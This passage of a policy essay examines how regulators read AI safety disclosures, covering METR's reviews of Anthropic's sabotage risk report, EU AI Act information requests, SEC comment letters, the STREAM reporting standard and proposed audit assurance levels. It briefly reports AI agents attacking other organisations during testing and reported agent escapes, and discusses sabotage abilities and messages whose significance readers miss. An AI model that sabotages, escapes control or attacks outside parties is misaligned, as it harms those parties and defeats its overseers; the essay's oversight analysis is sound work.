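| Effect on METR's objections | From 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 and 3 | 6 minor and 2 significant removed |
| What METR published | Review of the final draft | Reviews of both drafts |

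METR listed the objections it dropped after Anthropic's revision. One of the significant ones resembled the earlier complaint about "complex". METR had wanted Anthropic to describe more clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage, preferably in falsifiable claims, or else to state how complex a task the model would have to manage. METR dropped this objection in the second review, so Anthropic had presumably clarified the point by then.

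Even these lists miss some clarification. In one of the clearest disputes about a word's meaning, METR complained in its first review that Anthropic had used "plain-text" to mean both that a message consists of text and that people can easily interpret it. These differ because a person can read every word of a message without seeing its significance. The second review omits the complaint, although it still quotes the same sentence from Anthropic. The complaint had been one of two points under a single issue, and the other point remained, so the number of issues did not change.

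METR recommends that people read the February review, and the only reason it gives is that that review assesses the report "as originally received". Readers at the time also had a practical reason to prefer it, because Anthropic had not yet updated the public report. Anyone who read the public report alongside the March review would have missed eight objections that might still apply to it.

The February review is also better evidence of how clearly Anthropic writes without help. A regulator deciding whether to trust the company's next report, which may not get an outside review, would learn more from the first draft. The March review is more useful for judging how risky Opus 4.6 is, because it drew on more complete information. In both reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible.

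### The European Commission's power to ask

METR could question Anthropic only because the company agreed to answer, whereas the European Commission can require answers. Under the AI Act, as reproduced on the Commission's *Article 91* page, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model for its documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains fully responsible for their answers.

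The AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the company before sending a formal request. Article 91 does not prescribe how the dialogue should work. A dialogue seems better suited than a formal request to open questions such as "What did you mean by 'significant'?" because an official often needs one answer before knowing what to ask next. A formal request is better for putting the final answer on the record.

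If a company offers during a dialogue to take measures against a systemic risk, *Article 93, EU AI Act* allows the Commission to make the offer binding. A loosely worded promise in a safety framework could thus become a definite obligation, but companies that know this may be more guarded about what they offer.

Talks went slowly before the Commission had its enforcement powers. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in March 2026 an official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, though some smaller ones had been forthcoming. By May, the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access to it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered access to one of its models unprompted.

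The Commission used its powers within weeks of gaining them in August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets. One covered safety, security, independent outside evaluation and how companies monitor their models once they are on the market. The other covered copyright and training data, and went to companies that had neither published the required summaries nor taken part in earlier informal talks with the AI Office.

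Little is known about the replies. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, a Commission spokesman told reporters in October that the rules had already made providers hand over information, but declined to give details. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, said in Lisbon on 9 November that every company had answered the August requests and that officials were analysing the answers.

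She also said that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November about their models' attacks on other organisations during testing. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reported that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Other reports date questions about these incidents to October, so there may have been more than one round. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews article, reported that the AI Office had asked because it found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

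The two companies had already reported incidents to the Commission, but Virkkunen complained that the reports did not give a complete picture and that officials had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Asking a company what it meant cannot fix that problem, because a company that did not notice an attack will sincerely report that there was none and will repeat the mistake when asked to clarify.

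According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the matter expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies. It has not published the questions or the answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange has corrected any misunderstanding.

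A company gets another chance to explain itself before the Commission can fine it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to send the company preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing and submit evidence. The company can then see how the regulator has read its documents and point out a misreading. Correcting one this late is awkward, however, because officials have already built a case on their interpretation and the company has an incentive to dispute it.

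### Comment letters from the SEC

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has been asking companies about unclear financial documents for much longer. Its staff review filings and send comment letters that ask the company to explain a passage, justify an accounting choice or disclose more. The company replies in writing, often over several rounds, and may agree to amend the filing or change the next one. The SEC publishes the letters and replies after the review ends.

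*Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting* (Johnston and Petacchi, 2017) found signs in trading costs and in share price responses to earnings announcements that investors were better informed after these reviews. *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* (Brown, Tian and Tucker, 2018) found that companies that had received no letter changed the descriptions of risks in their annual reports more if the SEC had commented on an industry leader, a close rival or many companies in the same industry.

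Neither result shows directly that readers understood the revised filings as the companies meant them. The SEC also doesn't choose companies at random, so some filings might have improved anyway. And a company can satisfy the staff by adding cautious boilerplate, which makes a filing longer but not clearer.

The spillover finding is still relevant to AI, where only a handful of companies write the most important disclosures. If the AI Office asked one developer what "low risk" meant, the others could answer the same question in their next reports before being asked, but only if the office published it.

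### What asking costs

Asking takes time. METR spent about ten weeks on the pilot report and three on the Opus 4.6 report, each time with a single document and a willing company. The AI Office, which had about 125 staff in October, sent its first requests to more than 30 companies. It can't question all of them as closely as METR questioned Anthropic, so officials will have to limit their detailed questions to the sentences on which a decision depends.

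When the answers stay private, other readers may not benefit. In the sabotage report, Anthropic wrote that it lacked confidence in one test because it had not got the model's best performance, but it did not give the result. METR objected to the omission. Anthropic then told METR privately that the performance was low, and METR withdrew the objection even though the report had not changed. METR labels such cases "resolved by private correspondence", so the public can at least see that something is missing. Anthropic later added enough information to the report to satisfy METR.

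Private answers are also harder to track than redactions. Anthropic marked each of the report's five redactions with a footnote, and METR assessed whether the stated reasons were fair. But METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published what else it had shared in correspondence. For example, Anthropic disclosed there that one set of experiments had methodological problems and that the model would probably score lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability those experiments tested, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems.

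A company's answer about what it meant is stronger evidence if the reviewer asks before anything depends on it. Suppose she thinks the company is equally likely to have meant a clause broadly or narrowly, and it tells her it meant the narrow reading. Assume that a company that meant the narrow reading would always say so. If nothing yet depends on the answer, a company that meant the broad reading might give the same reply only 5 per cent of the time, by mistake, so her probability for the narrow reading should rise to about 95 per cent. If the broad reading would put the company in breach of the law, a company that meant it might give that reply 60 per cent of the time, so her probability should rise only to about 63 per cent.

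A late answer can still be useful for the future, because the company will find it hard to switch readings once it has committed to one in writing. But the reviewer and the company may have agreed on a meaning that suits them both. That doesn't establish what the clause meant when the company released the model, and people who relied on the old text had no part in the agreement.

Every method described so far also relies on the company's good faith. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. The Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer, which should discourage lies about facts, but it would be much harder to prove that a company had lied about what it meant by a word. Drafts and messages from the time would help, as would separate interviews with the people who wrote the sentence. If they disagree about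 what it meant, it probably never had a single intended meaning.

Even an honest company may not mention a choice that it thinks is obvious. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In capability tests, OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model was able to help but unwilling. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice, but Martino Lena objects that the system card doesn't distinguish it from a purely technical one. An official who didn't notice it would have no reason to ask what the results would be if refusals counted as failures. Martino Lena argues that regulators should specify where they want companies to justify such choices, so that regulators depend less on what each company thinks is worth mentioning.

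Reviewers who spend weeks talking to a company may also start to share its assumptions. Nobody seems to have measured this directly among AI reviewers, but METR's handling of the survey of 16 Anthropic staff gives a small reason for concern. In both reviews of the sabotage report, METR questioned the follow-up to that survey but still repeated the company's account that all five people with worrying first answers had changed them. It reported the missing answer only in its May review.

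European rules address the more obvious conflicts of interest. When the Commission appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission doesn't list familiarity with the company's way of thinking, which would be difficult to test for. Experts who have worked closely with developers may also be the ones who know what to ask.

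Having heard the company's explanation is most harmful when a reviewer has to judge whether a text is clear, because she may no longer notice the ambiguity. An agency could avoid this by keeping one official out of the exchange. After the company revises its report, that official would write down what she thinks the disputed sentence means before anyone tells her what the company intended.

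## Standards and reading procedures that fix meaning in advance

METR and Anthropic exchanged questions and drafts for two months in 2025, but the published report still did not define "complex". A reporting standard could have required Anthropic to define the word before METR saw the report. Auditors and regulators can also decide in advance how they will read a disclosure. Most of these measures are new, and the evidence that they prevent misreading is largely indirect.

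### A reporting standard for chemical and biological tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist of what a developer should report about tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. It draws on advice from 23 experts in government, AI companies, universities and civil society. The first version applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but not to trials with human participants. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test addresses, how the testers built and graded it, how they tried to bring out the model's best performance, the results, a baseline for comparison, and what the developer concluded.

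A report earns half a point on a criterion if it contains everything in a stated minimum, and a full point if it also contains all or most of a longer list. A report that lacks any part of the minimum earns nothing. The table shows the requirements for four of the criteria.

| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| What a score can show | Whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability | Which scores would indicate either, why, and whether the developer chose them before the test |
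| Safeguards | Which ones were active, and whether the testers tried to get round them | How hard the testers tried, or why they did not try |
| Statistical uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | How many times the testers ran the test |
| Conclusion about risk | What evidence could have changed it | Whether the developer registered this beforehand, in public or with a credible outsider |

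The first criterion in the table addresses the problem with "found no evidence". In a model answer by McCaslin and colleagues, an imaginary developer registers in advance that a score below 60 per cent, the level of a human novice, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems, while a higher score would be only minor evidence that it has the skill. A regulator who read this would know how much to infer from a low score and would not mistake a high one for proof of danger. The developer could still choose too generous a threshold, but it could not quietly change it after seeing the result.

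The developer must put all of this in one document, so that readers don't have to search for it as they would for many of the results in the Evaluation Cards database. Human expert scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper, for example, don't count. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

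*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When each practice was judged by its best example in any of the reports, the companies had met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, including 8 fully. The results for individual tests were much worse. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. None of the companies gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation or concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions.

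Reed and colleagues chose these reports partly because they were unusually detailed for their time. All three predate STREAM, so the scores show what companies omitted without the standard but cannot show whether it improves reporting. Apparently no one has tested whether regulators understand a STREAM-compliant report better than an ordinary one.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's test scores provide better evidence that the details matter. Google DeepMind compared them with the scores of earlier Gemini models and found the new model somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, which showed that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Most regulators would draw different conclusions from "better than the last version" and "about as good as an expert", although the comparison with experts is imperfect because they took a harder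 version of one test.

Results from that test, the Virology Capabilities Test, were also easy to misread in OpenAI's report. OpenAI used a format with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and an earlier model, o1, scored 59 per cent. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in virology protocols. SecureBio, which designed the test, later required models to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35 per cent. STREAM requires developers to point out departures from a test's recommended method, but SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation when OpenAI released the report. OpenAI did state which format it had used, but to prevent the misreading it would have had to realise that the easier format might hide an improvement.

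McCaslin and colleagues also wanted different people who used STREAM on the same report to give it similar scores in most cases. They had five people score two reports with a nearly finished version, then clarified the wording. They don't give an agreement rate, so it is hard to know how closely the scores matched.

### Three ways to check a safety framework

Auditors need a different method for checking promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes three ways to check whether a company follows its framework. A reviewer can grade each commitment as written. The company, or a firm it hires, can turn the commitments into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures that a reviewer can test. Or the reviewer can rate the maturity of the company's processes, usually on a five-level scale.

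Suppose a company promises in its framework to "promptly reassess a model's risks after a significant upgrade". It upgrades its models 20 times in a year, and its staff follow a written procedure each time. They finish 19 of the reassessments within 14 days each. The remaining one, for an upgrade that raised the model's score on the company's biology test by 8 percentage points, takes six weeks.

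| Method | What the reviewer checks | Likely result | Where judgement remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade the commitment as written | Whether the company reassessed "promptly" after each "significant" upgrade | Anything from compliant to non-compliant | What both words mean |
| Test a control | Whether staff finished within 14 days whenever the biology score rose by 5 points or more | One recorded failure | Whether 14 days and 5 points were good choices, and whether one failure breaks the promise |
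| Rate the process | Whether the procedure is fully defined, consistently followed and adequately measured | Probably compliant | Whether 19 out of 20 is "consistent", and which measures are adequate |

Grading against the framework as written takes the least effort, and outsiders can easily compare the verdict with the text. But each reviewer has to decide what the vague words mean, so two reviewers could agree on every date and test score and still reach opposite verdicts.

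Controls prevent most of that disagreement by making someone choose a meaning before the review. Writing them can also expose an ambiguity early. OpenAI's staff could not have written a control for the clause they and the Midas Project argued about without deciding whether the safeguards applied to every model with High cybersecurity capability or only to autonomous ones. They would probably have noticed the ambiguity long before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

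The disadvantage is that the company usually makes the choice. If it defined "promptly" as six months in an internal document, a reviewer could correctly report that it had passed every control, and the public would assume it had acted promptly. The company should therefore publish the control beside the verdict, unless that would reveal something dangerous. A reviewer may also test only a sample. If she checks 5 of the 20 reassessments at random, she has a 25 per cent chance of picking the late one.

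A maturity rating measures the quality of a company's practices rather than its compliance with a specific commitment. The company in the example has good habits and deserves some credit for them, but a regulator investigating the late reassessment would be wrong to be reassured by the rating. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors don't commonly use maturity frameworks to check compliance, and suggest grading commitments as written in a minimal review and using controls in more ambitious reviews.

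They expect controls to improve compliance because staff will find them easier to follow than vague promises. That is plausible, but they report no trial comparing the three methods. In Huang and colleagues' study, two assessors of AI security often gave different scores even though they shared a detailed guide. Specific instructions evidently still leave much to judgement when the evidence is thin.

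Some commitments may be too loose to turn into controls. A company that says it "may" consult outside experts keeps its promise whether it consults them or not. Stelling and colleagues concluded from their ratings of 12 frameworks that such discretionary language limits what regulators can verify, and that delays in specifying measures limit what anyone can assess before a risk materialises. They thought the frameworks might be more useful for companies' own risk management than for holding companies to account. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero for involving internal auditors, who would be the obvious people to keep controls up to date.

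### What an auditor's assurance level tells a reader

Readers can misinterpret the auditor's report as well as the company's. "Independently audited" could describe three weeks of testing or several years with full access to a company's models and records. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. But the accord sets no detailed technical standards for what they must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*.

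Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the auditor does | What a reader can conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for weeks or a few months, relying heavily on the company's statements | Standard tests and checks found no glaring problem | The tests missed an ability, or practice differs from the documents |
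| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months examining systems, internal records and staff accounts | Direct evidence supports the finding in the areas examined | There are problems elsewhere, or the company has hidden something for a long time |
| AAL-3, high | Monitors the company for years with full access | The finding is very likely to be true | The company has deceived the auditor in a very sophisticated way |
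| AAL-4, very high | Continuously verifies records and hardware | The finding holds even if the company tried to cheat | The company used a method of evasion that nobody knew about |

The example given of an AAL-1 finding is that a three-week evaluation "found no evidence" that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Without the label, a reader could take this as evidence that the system lacks the ability, or only as a report that the evaluation did not detect it. The label points to the second reading, because an AAL-1 auditor can miss abilities that only sophisticated elicitation would reveal.

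The label also limits how broadly the finding applies. An auditor may correctly find that a company's public chatbot is well controlled without examining a riskier model that only the company's staff use. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one part of a company as a finding about the whole. AAL-1 rules out few such errors, so an AAL-1 report supports few conclusions about the company in general.

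The levels measure how sure the auditor is of the findings, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. The company could still truthfully advertise that it had undergone a "high assurance" audit, and a hurried reader might mistake the level for a safety grade.

For now, readers will mostly see audits at the lower levels. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be feasible in 2027 with enough investment. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though these figures were very uncertain.

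They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to withdraw the finding automatically when an important assumption stops being true. This would keep readers from applying an old result to a system that has since gained new tools or lost a filter. METR did something similar when it listed what its judgement of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended on.

The levels are a proposal, and there seems to be no evidence yet on whether they change how people read an audit. An agency could test this cheaply by giving two groups of officials the same finding, showing the level label to only one group, and asking both how likely it is that the auditor missed something.

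### How much detail a framework should contain

California has to decide how specific it wants companies' frameworks to be. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues count this among the early choices that will affect how the state manages AI risks for years. They describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, under which companies design their own safety practices and publish evidence while public bodies check their claims. Choosing is difficult because acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

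Officials need detailed commitments, because they cannot check a promise that fits almost any conduct. But companies trusted to design their own practices also need flexibility, since they may have to replace a test when a better one appears. These needs conflict less if companies specify how they will make a decision and leave some freedom over what they decide. Homewood and colleagues cite Google DeepMind, which wrote that it expected its security measures "to evolve substantially". They suggest that such a company name the sources it will rely on, explain how it will choose new measures and make someone responsible for introducing them. An auditor could check all of that without the company having to predict which measures it will need in two years.

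Two companies can each define a term precisely and still define it differently. California could prevent this by putting common definitions in the baseline standards that, according to Random Lengths News, Governor Newsom's expert advisers recommended. A regulator could then compare two companies' claims without first working out whether they mean the same thing by "significant". But if a common definition were badly chosen, every company would repeat the mistake.

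### Procedures for the reader

Before opening a system card, a regulator can write down which tests would satisfy her and which results would change her decision. This guards against trusting a weak test because she likes the result. The best evidence comes from an experiment in financial auditing by Glover and colleagues. Listing a procedure's weaknesses beforehand made auditors trust it less, but made almost no difference to students. So an agency should probably give this task to people who know how AI tests fail.

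If her criteria turn out to be wrong, for instance because the company used a better test than any she thought of, she should change them and record why. McCaslin and colleagues likewise allow developers to depart from what they registered, provided they acknowledge doing so.

An agency can also have two people read a disclosure independently, as Reed and colleagues did for most of the tests they examined. Each analyst compared the test with the STREAM criteria, noted the relevant passages, and gave a rating with a short reason. All three researchers then discussed the ratings, settling most disagreements by consensus and a few by majority vote. They then sent their conclusions to the companies and considered any objections. This order is sensible because neither analyst could copy the other's first impression, and the companies could not explain an unclear passage before the analysts had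 judged it.

A second reader mainly catches individual slips. Suppose a document contains many sentences with two possible meanings, and each reader misreads 10 per cent of them, independently of the other. They will disagree on 18 per cent and make the same mistake on 1 per cent. If they settle four-fifths of their disagreements correctly, the final error rate is 0.18 × 0.2 + 0.01, or 4.6 per cent, which is less than half the rate for one reader. But if a sentence misleads everyone with the same training, adding a second reader with that training won't help. A biologist and a lawyer would probably make a better pair than two biologists.

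Reed and colleagues do not report how often their analysts agreed. All three had helped to write STREAM, so they probably agreed more often than officials new to it would. Even so, Reed and colleagues wrote that the rating unavoidably involved some subjective judgement and that reasonable observers could disagree with parts of it. The case shows that double reading is practical, but not how many errors it prevents.

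Readers seldom record the interpretation they rejected, though it takes only a few lines. Suppose a company writes that it tested a model "with safeguards removed". An official may decide that the safeguards include the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but note that the company might mean only the filters that screen its answers. She would add that if only the filters were removed, a low score could mean that the model refused to answer, not that it lacked the knowledge. If the company later confirms that it removed only the filters, her colleagues will know which conclusion to reconsider.

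Writing the note may also make an official notice an ambiguity she would otherwise have missed, although nobody appears to have tested this on safety disclosures. Under STREAM, companies must similarly report any notable disagreements over how to interpret their results. In one of the standard's invented examples, three of eight safety team members dispute the risk rating, and the company explains why. A regulator could learn more from this account of the dispute than from the rating alone.

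Agencies can prevent some disputes by publishing how they interpret the law. Mondaq advises companies' lawyers to write their own definitions of terms that SB 53 leaves undefined, such as "discover". Two companies that follow this advice could define "discover" differently and so choose different deadlines for identical incidents. Official guidance would prevent this. In the same guidance, agencies could ask companies to put numbers beside words such as "low", so that readers don't have to guess the probability.

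However, guidance helps only people who know about it, and most of the lenders in Capriotti and Waldrup's study did not recognise the official definition of "probable". An agency should therefore print its definitions on the reporting form as well as on its website.

### Problems with fixed rules

Definitions can quickly become outdated. National Law Review warns that rules prescribing every technical safeguard could soon become obsolete, and so can test thresholds. Once every new model scores above a human novice, the novice's score no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones. Where earlier models have already far surpassed human experts, STREAM lets a developer omit the human baseline and compare its model with other models instead. McCaslin and colleagues warn that such comparisons can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which each model looks unremarkable compared with the last even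 as the models' abilities become a serious concern.

McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" and expect to revise it. Version numbers and review dates help if readers judge an old disclosure by the definition in force when the company published it. Otherwise a revision meant to make future documents clearer could change the apparent meaning of past ones.

Precise rules also invite companies to satisfy the wording without serving the purpose. Under the hypothetical control above, a company could release three upgrades that each raised the biology score by 4 points, for a total of 12, without triggering a reassessment. Measuring from the last full assessment would close that loophole, but others would remain, such as improving the model at tasks the biology test doesn't cover. A reviewer should therefore check whether the company kept its original promise as well as whether it followed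 the control. This brings back some of the disagreement that the control removed, but a company would no longer pass automatically by deliberately staying under the limit.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to discourage superficial compliance with STREAM by asking concrete questions, such as what experience a test's writers had in its subject. But some of STREAM's requirements apply only in certain circumstances, and the researchers concede that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a company has ignored one that applied.

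STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a company can comply fully even if its tests are badly flawed. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Read literally, its criterion on conclusions gives full credit to a developer that explains what would have changed its mind and then admits that it registered nothing beforehand.

A high total can also mislead because McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies all the criteria. A report that scores 90 per cent but omits how the company elicited the model's abilities is therefore not close to a pass.

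A company could give its model a ten-question quiz on textbook biology, report every detail that STREAM requires, and earn full marks for its report without learning much about whether the model is dangerous. But a regulator reading the report would see that the test was a ten-question quiz, which she could not have known if the company had said only "we found no evidence".
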